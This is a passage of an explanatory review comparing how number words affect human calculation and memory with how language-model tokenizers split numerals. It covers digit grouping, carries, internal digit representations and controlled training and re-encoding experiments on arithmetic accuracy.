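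Even within one language, people calculate and remember better with numerals than with number words. They solve "4 + 2" faster than "four + two", which Brysbaert counts among the few well-established findings in this field. They can read both formats aloud equally fast, so reading speed does not explain the difference. People may recall the answer more readily from numerals because they usually do arithmetic with them. Children also did better on a word problem about marbles when it used "3" and "5" instead of "three" and "five". Chincotta found that people remembered more digits when they saw them as numerals than as words.

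### Typing can create a difference too

Hayek and colleagues found that a typed answer is not always neutral, although the experiment with Dutch and French speakers might suggest that it is. They tested 41 native speakers of Arabic, which has inversion, and 34 native speakers of Hebrew, which does not. The Arabic speakers were also fluent in Hebrew. Participants listened to lists of two to four two-digit numbers in their native language, with the tens first in some lists and the units first in others, and then repeated the lists aloud or typed them. The two groups were equally good at remembering single digits.

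When the Arabic speakers repeated the lists aloud, the order of tens and units made no difference for the shorter lists, but for lists of four numbers they did better with the familiar inverted order, in which the units come first. When they typed the lists, they did better on the shorter ones if they had heard the tens first. Numbers are typed with the tens first, so with inverted words they had to swap the digits while trying to remember the list.

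Typing removed a difference between languages in the addition experiment but created one here. In both cases, people did worse when the order of their number words did not suit the answer they had to give. Hayek and colleagues conclude that inversion matters only when people respond, and does not change how they store numbers in memory. This fits the results for Arabic speakers, but Hebrew speakers did worse with inverted words even when they answered aloud. They had never used such words, so unfamiliar words can evidently make a list harder to remember however people answer. Everyone also did the typing task first, so practice may have helped them when they spoke.

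The errors suggest that habit also plays a part. The Arabic speakers swapped digits more often than the Hebrew speakers, sometimes even when they had heard the tens first and did not need to reverse them. They may have become so used to reversing digits that they did it automatically.

### Adults who see only numerals

If number words shape how adults think about quantity, the effect should also appear when they neither hear nor say a number. Two studies from 2026 tested this. In *Language-dependency of the left-digit effect in number line estimation*, Sixtus, Lonnemann and colleagues (2026) showed each two-digit numeral for a fifth of a second to 80 English, 78 German and 76 Mandarin speakers. The participants then touched where they thought the number belonged on a line from 0 to 100.

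The researchers expected German speakers to give too much weight to the units digit, because they say it first. This would lead them to place 28 too high and 82 too low, so that the two numbers end up closer together. Before collecting the data, the researchers registered a plan to compare such pairs between German and English speakers. They found no difference, with an average distance of 28.41 units for the German speakers and 28.38 for the English speakers.

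Sixtus and colleagues then judged this a poor test, because the numbers in a pair like 28 and 82 are so far apart that any general tendency to squeeze or stretch the line affects the result. They looked instead at how much farther right people placed a number for each additional unit within a decade, for example between 21 and 29. A perfectly accurate person would score 1. German speakers averaged 0.89, English speakers 0.80 and Mandarin speakers 0.66, so German speakers did give the units more weight. The criticism of the first test is reasonable, but the researchers chose the second test after the planned one had failed. However, a mathematical model of the placements in the same paper showed no significant difference between German and English speakers. The small difference between these two groups needs a new study to confirm it.

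Another of their predictions was that English speakers would place the teens relatively high, because English has inversion in the teens ("fourteen") but not in the twenties. English speakers did so, placing the teens 1.0 unit too low on average and the twenties 2.3 units too low. But Mandarin speakers showed the same pattern (2.2 and 3.7 units too low) even though Mandarin has no inversion, so inversion may not explain the English result. Sixtus and colleagues suggest a separate explanation for Mandarin, in which 19 starts with the large number "ten" and 20 with the small number "two". That is possible, but without the Mandarin speakers, who were not part of the original plan, the English result would have looked like clear support for the theory.

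Mandarin speakers were also the least accurate of the three groups, despite their transparent number words. As in the studies of children, the groups may have differed in more than language, which is a reason to test bilinguals. Sixtus and colleagues describe an experiment by Savelkouls, Williams and Barth, who read numbers aloud to 40 people who spoke Dutch and English and to 20 who spoke only English. The monolinguals placed numbers like 29 and 31 too far apart, as if they gave too much weight to the change from a 2 to a 3. The bilinguals did not do this, even when they heard the numbers in English. If the difference came from the words they had just heard, switching to English should have made them respond more like the monolinguals. Perhaps growing up with Dutch number words has a lasting effect, but the two groups may also have differed in some other way.

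In the other study from 2026, *Number comparison in bilinguals is not affected by their second language*, Göbel, Shiron and colleagues measured how much longer people take to compare misleading pairs such as 47 and 62 than easy pairs such as 42 and 57. Earlier studies found that this delay was 7 to 13 milliseconds longer in speakers of languages with inversion. The 2026 study tested whether using English a lot shortens the delay in German speakers.

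They first compared 31 German speakers who rarely used English with 30 who lived in an English-speaking country and used English regularly. The delay was 24 milliseconds in the first group and 14 in the second. In another experiment, 39 bilinguals described a picture in German or English before each pair of numbers, to bring one of the languages to mind. The delay was 26 milliseconds after German and 41 after English, the opposite of what they had expected. Neither difference was statistically significant.

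The title of the paper is too confident. In the first experiment, the difference was 10 milliseconds, about as large as the differences that earlier studies found between speakers of different languages. The data were only 1.7 times as likely if English had no effect as if it had one, and 2.5 times as likely in the second experiment, which is weak evidence for no effect. The groups were also smaller than planned, because the researchers had trouble finding German speakers who hardly use English. Even if the effect is real, it would barely change a test score. The participants needed about three quarters of a second per pair and got 97% of them right, whereas the order of the number words changed the Czech children's error rate in dictation by 12 percentage points.

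## How language models split numbers, and what that does to arithmetic

Czech speakers can say 25 in two ways, but a language model receives each numeral only as the tokens its tokenizer produces from it.

### From frequent pairs to fixed groups

Most tokenizers build their vocabulary with byte-pair encoding. This method repeatedly merges neighbouring pieces that often occur together in a sample of text, until the vocabulary reaches the desired size (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026, *How Long Is a Piece of String?*). If "1" and "9" often appear side by side, "19" becomes a token, which may later be merged into a longer token such as "1999".

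OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020) had no special rule for numbers. Small numbers and recent years got tokens of their own because they are common in text. The tokenizer cut other numbers into whatever pieces it had, so neighbouring numbers could look quite different:

- 2249 became 2|249
- 2250 became 22|50
- 2251 became 225|1

The first token stands for 2,000 in 2249, for 2,200 in 2250 and for 2,250 in 2251. A child can add 1 to a number by changing the last digit and carrying if necessary, but these tokens do not follow that rule, so a model has to learn many special cases or memorize the answers.

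Developers solved this problem by splitting numbers before the merging starts. A review by Buckley (2024) describes two common rules. One gives every digit its own token, so the model needs ten number tokens. The other allows groups of up to three digits, which takes 1,110 tokens (10 with one digit, 100 with two and 1,000 with three, including strings like "007"). Meta's first two Llama models used single digits. According to *SuperBPE* (2025), OpenAI introduced groups of three with GPT-3.5, and the developers of Llama 3 and OLMo 2 borrowed the idea.

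The rule about groups of three only sets an upper limit. Altıntaş and colleagues point out that if "123" is missing from the vocabulary, 12345 becomes 1|23|45 instead of 123|45. The split also depends on which end the tokenizer starts from. Starting from the left turns 1000 into 100|0, while starting from the right gives 1|000, which splits the number where English speakers put a comma.

Open models in 2026 still split numbers differently. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen models use single digits, while OpenAI's open models and the newer Llamas have a token for every number of up to three digits. Olmo 3 also uses mainly groups of three, according to *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026). Solar Open, built with Korean in mind, uses single digits, and the *Solar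 Open Technical Report* (2026) gives better arithmetic as a reason. LLM-jp-4, built with Japanese in mind, also uses single digits, according to the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026).

Trinity Large, from the American company Arcee, groups digits from the right. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues chose this method because earlier research had found that it improves arithmetic (*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, 2026). Because a program has to find the end of a number before it can group the digits this way, their first version sometimes took minutes on a document with very long strings of digits. They now cut such strings into pieces of at most 510 digits first. Buckley expected in 2024 that all future models would group from the right, but this has not happened.

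Anthropic does not publish the tokenizer of its Claude models, so outsiders have to infer how it works. Buckley asked Claude 3 to copy "1000" with a limit on the length of the reply, and the reply stopped at "1". A model that groups digits from the left would have produced "100" first. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) counted the tokens in numbers for two newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Fable 5.1. The count rose at the first, fourth and seventh digit, and so on, which shows groups of three. The paper concludes that the groups start from the left, but the counts cannot show this, because a four-digit number takes two tokens whether grouping starts from the left or the right.

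### One sum, split three ways

The sum 8765 + 4321 = 13086 shows why the direction matters. Grouped from the left, it reads:

876|5 + 432|1 = 130|86

If a tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, the sum 8,765 + 4,321 = 13,086 becomes 876|5 + 432|1 = 130|86. The token 876 stands for 8,760 and 432 stands for 4,320, but 130 stands for 13,000. Adding 876 and 432 gives 1308, so the model has to put 130 in one token and the 8 in the next, together with the 6 from 5 + 1.

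The groups shift because the answer has one more digit than the numbers being added. In 4765 + 4321 = 9086, where the answer has no extra digit, the groups line up even when they are formed from the left (476|5 + 432|1 = 908|6). Groups also fail to line up when the two numbers differ in length. In 12345 + 678, the tokenizer splits the first number into 123|45 and leaves 678 whole, so 123 counts hundreds and 678 counts units. A model that groups digits from the left therefore has to use different procedures for sums that look similar to a person.

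Grouped from the right, the first sum reads:

8|765 + 4|321 = 13|086

Now 765 + 321 = 1,086, which gives the token 086 and a carry of 1. Adding the carry to the remaining digits gives 8 + 4 + 1 = 13. This is ordinary column addition with three digits per column. The answer can still need more tokens than either number. In an example from Hugging Face's *From Digits to Decisions*, 999 and 111 are one token each, but their sum, 1110, takes two. Adding commas to the numbers forces the groups to line up this way, and Buckley found that it improved addition in all the models that did not already group from the right.

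With one token per digit, the sum reads:

8|7|6|5 + 4|3|2|1 = 1|3|0|8|6

When each digit is its own token, no token mixes digits from different columns, and the model has only 100 pairs of digits to learn, compared with a million pairs of three-digit groups. But long numbers take up to three times as many tokens, which makes the model slower and more expensive to run. The model still has to work out each digit's place value from the number of digits after it.

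### Carries run the other way

People who add on paper start with the units and carry to the left. A model writes its answer from the left, so it must account for carries from columns it hasn't reached yet. For example, 8765 + 4234 = 12,999, but 8765 + 4235 = 13,000. Changing the last digit of the question by one changes the second digit of the answer. The whole question is in the model's input, but unless the model writes out its working first, it must compute the chain of carries in the single pass that produces that second digit.

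Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann argue in *The Lookahead Limitation* that models add using a shortcut that looks only one digit ahead. To write the first digit of 147 + 293, such a model checks the tens, which add up to 13, so there must be a carry. In 147 + 255, the tens add up to 9, so the carry depends on the units, and the shortcut can't determine the first digit.

The test used small models from 2023 and 2024, which had to answer immediately. The table shows how often each model got the first digit of the answer right on 100 sums of each type. Mistral 7B and the two Gemma 2 models use one token per digit, while Llama 3 writes a three-digit answer as a single token.

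| Type of sum | Example | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231 + 124 = 355 | 100% | 98% | 100% | 99% |
| Carry from units to tens only | 236 + 125 = 361 | 100% | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| Carry from tens to hundreds | 252 + 163 = 415 | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Tens add up to 9, carry from units | 246 + 155 = 401 | 77% | 68% | 94% | 100% |
| Tens add up to 9, no carry | 256 + 142 = 398 | 71% | 75% | 80% | 100% |

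The single-digit models had trouble exactly where the shortcut would fail. They handled a carry from the tens almost perfectly but did badly on sums like 256 + 142, which have no carry, so carrying itself was not the problem.

But the models must have used more than one digit of lookahead. If a model ignored the units, it could not tell the last two types of sum apart, and it would average about 50% on them however it guessed. The three models averaged between 72% and 87%. Baeumel and colleagues also tried to read the units digit of the answer from the models' internal values while the models were writing the first digit. They succeeded less than 24% of the time, compared with about 10% for guessing, so the models seem to have had weak information about the units.

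The paper also calls the shortcut an upper limit on performance, which is too strong. It calculates that a model using the shortcut would get the first digit right in 97.4% of sums of two numbers, but it treats all 19 possible sums of two digits as equally likely, when 9 is the most common. With random digits, the tens digits add up to 9 in a tenth of cases, so the limit should be about 95%. Gemma 2 9B scored 98.8%, which is above both figures.

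The shortcut gets worse as the model adds more numbers, because carries can then be larger than 1. With four numbers, the carry can range from 0 to 3. If the tens digits add up to 28, the carry into the hundreds is 2 or 3, depending on the units digits. The single-digit models' accuracy fell roughly as predicted, and somewhat faster with eight or more numbers.

Llama 3 did not have this problem with carries in three-digit answers because it produces all three digits as one token. The researchers therefore gave it six-digit numbers, which it splits into two tokens. The larger version, Llama 3 70B, got the thousands digit, which is the last digit of the first token, right in 79% of sums without carries, 67% of sums with a carry from the hundreds, and 48% of sums where the carry began in the tens. Grouping digits in threes therefore moves the difficulty to the boundary between tokens. But the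 model did poorly even without carries, so they explain only some of its errors.

The best evidence that models use the next digit comes from an experiment that altered neuron activity inside Gemma 2 9B. Baeumel's group took the activity of the neurons linked to the tens digit in 347 + 482, where the tens produce a carry, and inserted it while the model was solving 347 + 231, where they don't. The probability that the answer would start with the correct 5 fell by about 50 percentage points, and the probability of a 6 rose by almost as much.

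### Digits inside the model

A model that splits numbers into groups of three digits receives 512 as one token, which doesn't show the separate digits. Yet such models seem to learn which digits each token contains. Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, first noticed this in the errors of Llama 3 8B. For 132 + 238 + 324 + 139, which equals 833, Llama was more likely to answer 633 or 823, with one digit wrong, than a closer number such as 831 or 834. A model that adds approximate quantities should make the closer errors. When Llama added between four and eight numbers, about 80% of its errors were in a single digit, often not the last one.

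The same thing happened when the model had to pick the larger of two numbers that differed in only one digit. It was right 94% of the time when the units differed and 92% of the time when the hundreds differed. If it had compared quantities, the hundreds should have been much easier.

Levy and Geva then trained probes, which are small programs that try to read one piece of information from a model's internal values. Their probes looked for each digit *d* as a point on a circle:

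(cos(2π*d*/10), sin(2π*d*/10))

This works like a clock face with ten hours, where 9 is next to 0. The probes were trained on 1,800 numbers and tested on 200 others. On average, they recovered all the digits of a number 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, although only Mistral receives digits one by one. Probes for the digits in most other bases succeeded at most 16% of the time.

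A probe for the whole number almost never worked, but this is a demanding test because the 2,000 points on the circle lie very close together. Levy and Geva mention earlier research in which a simpler probe estimated a number's size quite well but not exactly. Models may therefore store a number's rough size as well as its digits.

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so the researchers also changed the stored digits. For example, while Llama was working on 375 + 0, they moved the tens digit to the opposite side of the circle, which should turn 375 into 325. The model gave exactly the intended answer in 10 to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and came close in about half. When they changed the number's overall size instead, the model gave the intended answer less than 1% of the time. The stored digits clearly affect the answer, but the model probably gets information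 about the number from elsewhere too.

Newer research suggests that this is common. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, could read a number's last digit (its remainder after division by ten) almost perfectly from models of very different sizes. They also warn that repeating patterns in the stored values for numbers are weaker evidence. Every system they examined had patterns that repeat every two, five and ten numbers, but so does a list of how often each number occurs in text, which contains no arithmetic. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a stronger ten-number pattern than a modern network trained on the same text, but a probe trying to read the last digit from the LSTM did no better than guessing.

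### Tokens also hide letters

Tokens hide the letters in words just as they hide the digits in numbers. Roberts and colleagues found that "antidisestablishmentarianism" takes four to nine tokens, depending on the tokenizer, and six in GPT-5. A person can count the i's by looking at the letters, but a model must have learned which letters each token contains. It can learn this from text that spells words out, for example, but predicting ordinary sentences rarely requires it. A model may therefore score low on letter counting because it doesn't know how the word is spelled, rather than because it can't count.

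The same word can also be represented by different tokens. Altıntaş and colleagues note that many tokenizers treat "hello" with a space before it and "hello" without one as different tokens, so a model may have to learn the spelling twice.

Some models avoid the problem by reading text as bytes, the units in which computers store characters. In English, each byte is roughly one letter. But ByT5, a byte-based tokenizer, needs 4.4 tokens for an average English word, while the other tokenizers that Altıntaş's group compared need between 1.1 and 1.8. Longer sequences take more computation, so developers accept tokens that hide individual letters.

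### How far the comparison with number words goes

Like number words, tokens can show or hide the structure of a number. The Chinese word for 59 names the tens and the units, much as single-digit tokens keep the 5 and the 9 apart. A three-digit token is more like the English "twelve", which doesn't show that the number is ten plus two. French number words change their rules at 70 and 80. GPT-2 also split numbers inconsistently, but its splits could change from one number to the next.

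Llama 3 did better on three-digit sums than the models with single-digit tokens, because it could write the whole answer at once. It did so even though its tokens are opaque, and opaque number words seem to handicap children learning to count. The benefits of transparent number words are therefore a poor guide to which tokens will help a model. The models also differ in their training, so this result does not show that opaque tokens are better.

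The comparison can also mislead when it comes to inversion, the naming of units before tens. Inversion leads German-speaking children to swap digits when they write numbers, but starting with the units helps with addition because carries begin there. Baeumel and colleagues cite research in which models became better at arithmetic when they had to work from right to left.

People can also understand numbers without reading numerals. Children learn to speak and to count objects before they read numerals, so they can understand a number that they write down wrongly. A language model receives every number in its text through the tokenizer, including numbers written as words. Models that accept images can also receive numerals as images, but they still write their answers in tokens.

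This makes tokens harder to rule out as a cause than number words. Psychologists could avoid number words by showing Dutch and French speakers numerals and having them type their answers, but a language model cannot answer a written sum without tokens. Researchers can only change the tokens, for example by adding commas or spaces.

The research on Welsh digits does not apply directly to language models either. A model can refer back to every token of a short question at each step, so a number that takes more tokens does not fade the way a list of long number words may fade from a person's memory. Extra tokens may still make a sum harder, because the model has to work out which ones belong together.

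The Basque experiments offer a closer parallel, because Basque speakers seem to get practice at 20 + 15 from saying 35. Likewise, a model learns by predicting the tokens in its training text, so its tokenizer determines which pieces of numbers it is trained to produce. Adding commas to a question changes the tokens the model receives, but not the ones it was trained to produce.

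## Training experiments in which only the tokenizer differs

Llama 3 did better on three-digit sums than models with single-digit tokens, but these were finished models that also differed in their training. Researchers can largely avoid this problem by training several models from scratch on the same data and changing only the tokenizer. This takes a lot of computing even at a small scale. Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models, each with about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and each model took three to five days on eight high-end chips.

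### One digit at a time or three

Hugging Face trained models of about 1.45 billion parameters on the same mixture of web text, mathematics and code, using four ways of splitting numbers into tokens. It then gave the models five solved examples and asked them to add, subtract, multiply or divide. The table shows how often they were right.

| Length of the numbers | Byte-pair encoding with no rule for numbers | Groups of three from the left | Groups of three from the right | Single digits |
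|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 digit | 72% | 72% | 75% | 76% |
| 2 digits | 37% | 43% | 46% | 44% |
| 3 digits | 6% | 7% | 11% | 26% |
| 4 digits | 3% | 4% | 6% | 18% |
| 5 digits | 2% | 3% | 5% | 14% |

On numbers of three or more digits, the model with single-digit tokens got more than twice as many problems right as any other. The comparison of finished models had suggested the opposite, so Llama 3's good results probably came from something other than its tokenizer.

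The four models also differed in how their tokenizers split words and in their number of layers, since models with larger vocabularies got fewer layers to keep the total size the same. The two models that group digits in threes share a vocabulary, so they have neither difference. Of these two, the one that groups from the right did better at every length. Hugging Face also retrained one model from different random starting values to measure how much scores vary by chance, and most of the improvements were larger than this variation, except in multiplication. Moving the boundaries between tokens was therefore enough to change how well a model learned arithmetic. The differences between tokenizers were smaller on word problems.

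Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Behavior for Large Language Models regarding Numeral Systems*, treated the choice of tokens as a choice of number base. Single digits amount to base 10, pairs to base 100 and groups of three to base 1000. They trained open models from the Pythia family, in five sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on about 8,000 to 524,000 addition or multiplication problems. When the models started from random values, those using base 10 needed fewer problems to reach the same performance. Misaligned columns cannot explain this, because the digits were grouped from the right. Zhou and colleagues think the reason is that base 10 has only ten number tokens, so each appears in the training problems far more often than each of the thousand tokens in base 1000.

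The researchers also fine-tuned pretrained Pythia models on the same problems. On addition problems, the three bases then did about equally well, even though Pythia had originally learned numbers in multi-digit tokens, which should have favoured base 1000. According to the abstract, this is true of fine-tuning in general, but base 10 kept its lead in the multiplication results.

The models did badly on numbers longer than those they were trained on, but the length at which they failed depended on the tokenizer. One base-10 model was trained on numbers of up to ten digits. Given 83,186,863,480 + 3, it ignored the last digit of the first number and answered 8,318,686,351. A base-1000 model got about 90% of sums with an 11-digit number right, because 11 digits take four tokens, just as ten digits do. Its accuracy fell to zero once a number needed a fifth token. A test with 11-digit numbers would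 make the base-1000 model look much better at generalizing, but only because those numbers are within its four-token limit.

Single-digit tokens are a small change, and researchers have tried bigger ones. *Are Non-BPE Tokenizers Ready to Improve LLM Numeracy?* (2026) compares standard byte-pair encoding with three alternatives:

- switching a model to a tokenizer with controlled groups of digits, by training it to imitate a model that uses the old one
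- representing each number with a special token and a separate code for its value
- reading and writing bytes instead of tokens.

None of the alternative tokenization methods beat the standard method when the researchers considered both arithmetic and general language ability. This is consistent with the results for single digits, since developers can split numbers into digits and still use byte-pair encoding for everything else. Switching an existing model to new tokens is also a harder test of those tokens than training a model with them from the start.

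### Fourteen tokenizers and altered questions

Altıntaş and colleagues studied whether a model still gives the right answer when the text of a question changes. They took tokenizers from existing models, including GPT-2, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 3, and trained a new model with each. Tokens shared by several tokenizers had the same embedding values in all those models at the start of training.

The test used easy multiple-choice questions, such as naming the capital of France, in English, Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish. Native speakers altered the questions in ways that keep the meaning but change the tokens. They added typing errors, left out accents, or typed Turkish as if on an English keyboard. The researchers then calculated each model's relative drop in accuracy:

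(accuracy on the original questions − accuracy on the altered questions) ÷ accuracy on the original questions

A model that falls from 80% to 60% has a relative drop of 0.25. Averaged over 11 kinds of alteration, the drop ranged from 0.17 for TokenMonster, an unusual tokenizer with only 32,000 tokens, to 0.27 for Mistral's Tekken tokenizer.

This measure can make weak models look better than they are. A model that guesses among four options still gets 25%, so one that starts at 50% can hardly lose more than half its score. Among 20 multilingual models from other developers, the one with the smallest drop, 0.09, was a small model that answered only half of the original questions correctly. But this effect explains little of TokenMonster's lead, because the model with TokenMonster was only somewhat less accurate on the original questions than the one with Gemma 2's tokenizer.

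The other 13 tokenizers are hard to tell apart, with average drops between 0.22 and 0.27. When the researchers trained three models with the same Llama 3.2 tokenizer but different random starting values, the drops were 0.24, 0.26 and 0.27. Random starting values could therefore account for many of the differences in the ranking.

Some effects on particular kinds of text are far too large to be due to chance. Decorative characters, such as circled or superscript letters, caused an average drop of 0.53, but only 0.11 with the tokenizer of XGLM, a multilingual model from Meta. This tokenizer converts many such characters to ordinary ones before the model receives them. The same conversion turns 10² into 102, so the model cannot tell the two apart.

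Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that the tokenizer affects robustness more than a model's size or the length of its training. They trained models of three sizes with the Llama 3.2 tokenizer. Accuracy on the original questions rose from 78% at 300 million parameters to 87% at one billion and 93% at seven billion, while the relative drop in accuracy on altered text was 0.26, 0.26 and 0.22. Larger models were almost as sensitive to altered text as smaller ones. But the experiment used only one tokenizer, so it cannot show that the tokenizer caused this sensitivity.

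The paper's own tests of finished models suggest the opposite. Google's Gemma 2 9B had a drop of 0.13, compared with 0.26 for the small model trained with the same tokenizer. For Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, the figures were 0.11 and 0.26. The finished models are larger, had much more training and learned from different data, so it is unclear which of these helped. The improvement is larger than the difference between the best and worst of the 14 tokenizers, though the paper calls it modest.

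### Equal training is hard to define

Each of the 14 models trained on about 100 billion tokens, but a token covers more text in some tokenizers than in others. The model with ByT5's byte-level tokenizer trained on 100 gigabytes of text, the one with TokenMonster on 216 and the one with XGLM's tokenizer on 477. The researchers equalized tokens rather than text because training on the same text would have given some models many more training steps, and the length of training strongly affects performance. Developers also usually plan training by number of tokens.

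To check whether this choice mattered, the researchers retrained four models on the same text. This meant 105 billion tokens for the model with Llama's tokenizer and 170 billion for the model with the tokenizer of Comma, which comes from a project using openly licensed text. The table compares the average relative drops.

| Tokenizer | Same number of tokens | Same text |
|---|---|---|
| Comma | 0.22 | 0.24 |
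| Llama 3.2 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

The paper presents this as confirmation, and all four models did remain sensitive to altered text. But Comma's lead disappeared, which suggests that the lead came from the training budget or chance. The researchers did not retrain the ByT5 and TokenMonster models, which had seen the least text.

A larger vocabulary also makes a model bigger, because every token needs its own list of values. In *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance*, Lopardo, Salim and colleagues (2026) compared 14 models whose total size ranged from 1.3 to 2.3 billion parameters for this reason alone. The models' average scores on ordinary benchmarks differed by 4.5 percentage points, and scores on one of them, which tests analogies, ranged from 36% to 82%. Vocabulary size cannot be the whole explanation,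 since three tokenizers with about 250,000 tokens each were spread across the ranking.

Lopardo and colleagues then compared 29 measures of tokenizers across 159 models, and none reliably predicted how good a model would be across languages, tasks and groups of models. Scores on tests of spelling and letter manipulation were also mostly only weakly related to the models' other scores. Tokenizers clearly affect what models learn, but nobody can yet predict which tokenizer will produce the better model.

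Meister (2026), in *TokEval*, built 44 tokenizers with vocabularies of about 128,000 tokens and used them to train models of 1.27 billion parameters. Keeping vocabulary size constant prevented it from distorting the comparison, but other differences between the tokenizers still could. Models did worse on an English grammar test if their tokenizers split numbers into groups of three from the right, but the grouping probably did not cause the lower scores. Meister found that the correlation largely reflected five tokenizers built with a different algorithm, which happened to use single digits and also had some of the best grammar scores. A tokenizer that grouped digits perfectly from the right had an average grammar score. Measuring the effect of digit grouping therefore requires tokenizers that differ only in how they group digits.

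### Reading digits and writing digits

A language model normally uses the same tokens to read and to write, so an ordinary training experiment cannot show whether input or output tokenization matters more. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) separated the two in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*. They trained very small models, with about 3.4 million parameters, to add three-digit numbers. Some models read each digit as a token and others read each whole number as one token. Within each group, some wrote the answer digit by digit and others wrote it as one token.

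They expected the output tokens to matter more, because training adjusts a model according to the probability it gave the correct next token. For 347 + 231 = 578, a model that writes one digit at a time makes three predictions with ten possible answers each, while a model that writes the whole number as one token makes a single prediction with 1,000 possible answers. Random guessing would succeed equally often either way, since (1/10)³ = 1/1000.

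However, the models get different feedback. Suppose the answer is 578 and a model writes 577. If the model writes digits, the program corrects the last digit and reinforces the other two. If it writes whole numbers, 577 is a single wrong token, and the correction doesn't show that two of the digits were right. The models are therefore learning different tasks, even though the sums are the same. If this difference in feedback is what matters, models that write the same kind of token should behave alike, whatever kind they read.

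The researchers wrote all the numbers backwards, so that 347 + 231 = 578 became 743 + 132 = 875. A model that writes one digit at a time then starts with the units, so every carry comes from a column it has already added. The table shows the average accuracy in each condition.

| Model reads | Model writes | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | Digits | 100% |
| Digits | Whole numbers | 98.9% |
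| Whole numbers | Digits | 98.6% |
| Whole numbers | Whole numbers | 85.3% |

The prediction was that the two kinds of model that write whole numbers would have similar scores, but one was almost perfect and the other was wrong about one time in seven. Replacing digits with whole numbers on either the input or the output side lowered accuracy by about one percentage point if the model still had digits on the other side, and by about 13 if it did not. Perhaps a model needs digits on at least one side to learn how numbers are built, because the 1,000 whole-number tokens are otherwise arbitrary symbols.

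However, the table covers only the five most accurate saved versions of each kind of model, chosen from many training runs, so it shows what the models can achieve under good conditions, not how reliably they learn. The training runs themselves give stronger evidence that output tokens matter. Baeumel and colleagues found that, with the best settings, models writing numbers digit by digit learned quickly and reliably, while models writing each number whole often did not, whichever tokens they read.

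The researchers also used probes to see which digits of the answer a model had worked out before it started writing. In models that write the whole number at once, the probes could find all three digits by the last layer, as expected, since these models have to produce all three together. In models that write one digit at a time, the probes found the units but did little better than guessing on the tens and hundreds. These models apparently calculate each digit only when they need to write it.

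In the normal order, where carries can affect the first digit, models that write one digit at a time did some of the work for later digits in advance. The table shows how often the probes found the second and third digits of the answer in the last layer. Guessing would succeed about 10% of the time.

| Model reads | Digit of the answer | Numbers reversed | Normal order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Second | 11% | 29% |
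| Digits | Third | 10% | 13% |
| Whole numbers | Second | 12% | 69% |
| Whole numbers | Third | 18% | 56% |

All these models write numbers one digit at a time, but when the digits were in the normal order, the probes found far more digits in the models that read each number as a single token. The input tokens therefore also seem to affect how a model calculates, which the paper's emphasis on output obscures.

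The accuracy scores fit the theory better with the digits in the normal order. All the selected models that write digits scored 100%. Those that write whole numbers scored 93% to 100% if they read digits, and 87% to 93% if they did not. But small differences between these scores mean little. For a model that both reads and writes whole numbers, reversing the digits only changes which arbitrary symbol stands for which number, so the task is equally hard in either order. Yet the selected models of this kind averaged 85% in the first experiment and 90% in the second.

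The experiment is good evidence that output tokens affect how easily a model learns addition and when it works out each digit. It does not show that input tokens are unimportant. It also leaves out later stages of training, in which developers may reward a model for a correct final answer after it has written out its working. Such rewards may make the choice of tokens less important.

### When a low score is a real lack of skill

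A tokenizer can change what a model learns, so some effects of format are real differences in skill. Hugging Face's model that split numbers into groups of three digits from the left solved 7% of the three-digit problems, while the one that split them into single digits solved 26%. Raising the first model's score to compensate for its tokenizer would be a mistake, because training with that tokenizer left it worse at arithmetic, and anyone using it as a calculator would get wrong answers.

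The limits caused by a poor choice of tokens may not be permanent, though. Zhou and colleagues' models with larger bases mainly needed more training, so a tester cannot infer a model's abilities from its tokenizer alone. These experiments also compare different models, so they cannot show whether a particular model has a skill that it would show if the question were written differently. Testing for that requires giving the same model the same question in more than one format.

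## The same question re-encoded for the same model

Re-encoding a question means changing its format without adding information about the answer. If researchers re-encode questions for one trained model, its size, training and tokenizer stay the same, so they cannot explain a difference in scores. This test is the closest equivalent to dictating numbers to the same Czech children in two orders.

### Commas in long sums

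In an early experiment of this kind, *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on adding two numbers of seven to nine digits each. Both models split digits into groups of three from the left, so 8302080 becomes 830|208|0. Writing the number with commas (8,302,080) makes the groups line up from the right. With eight solved examples in the same format, commas raised accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% for GPT-4.

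That test had only 90 sums, but a set of 1,300 showed where GPT-3.5 went wrong. Without commas, it solved 94% of the sums whose answer had as many digits as one of the numbers being added, but only 8% of those whose answer had an extra digit, because the digit groups in the answer then no longer lined up with those in the numbers being added. In almost all of these wrong answers, the first three digits were right and the fourth, which begins the second token, was wrong. The number of carries made no clear difference. GPT-3.5's score on long sums could therefore have been anywhere from 8% to 94%, depending on how many answers had an extra digit, which few testers would think to control for.

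Spaces, full stops, dollar signs and hash signs worked about as well as commas in the same places, which suggests that commas didn't help just because they are familiar in large numbers. Commas also add tokens, and each extra token gives a model more computation. To test whether this could explain the gain, Singh and Strouse used separators that grouped digits from the left (830,208,0) and, in another test, added spaces around the plus and equals signs. Neither change brought accuracy close to the level with correctly placed commas, and the misplaced separators often lowered it.

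GPT-3.5 could also regroup the digits itself. When the solved examples repeated each sum with commas before giving the answer, the model did nearly as well as when the question already had commas. It improved less when only the answer had commas. The model evidently had the skill to add such numbers, but did not use it unless the regrouped digits were already in the text.

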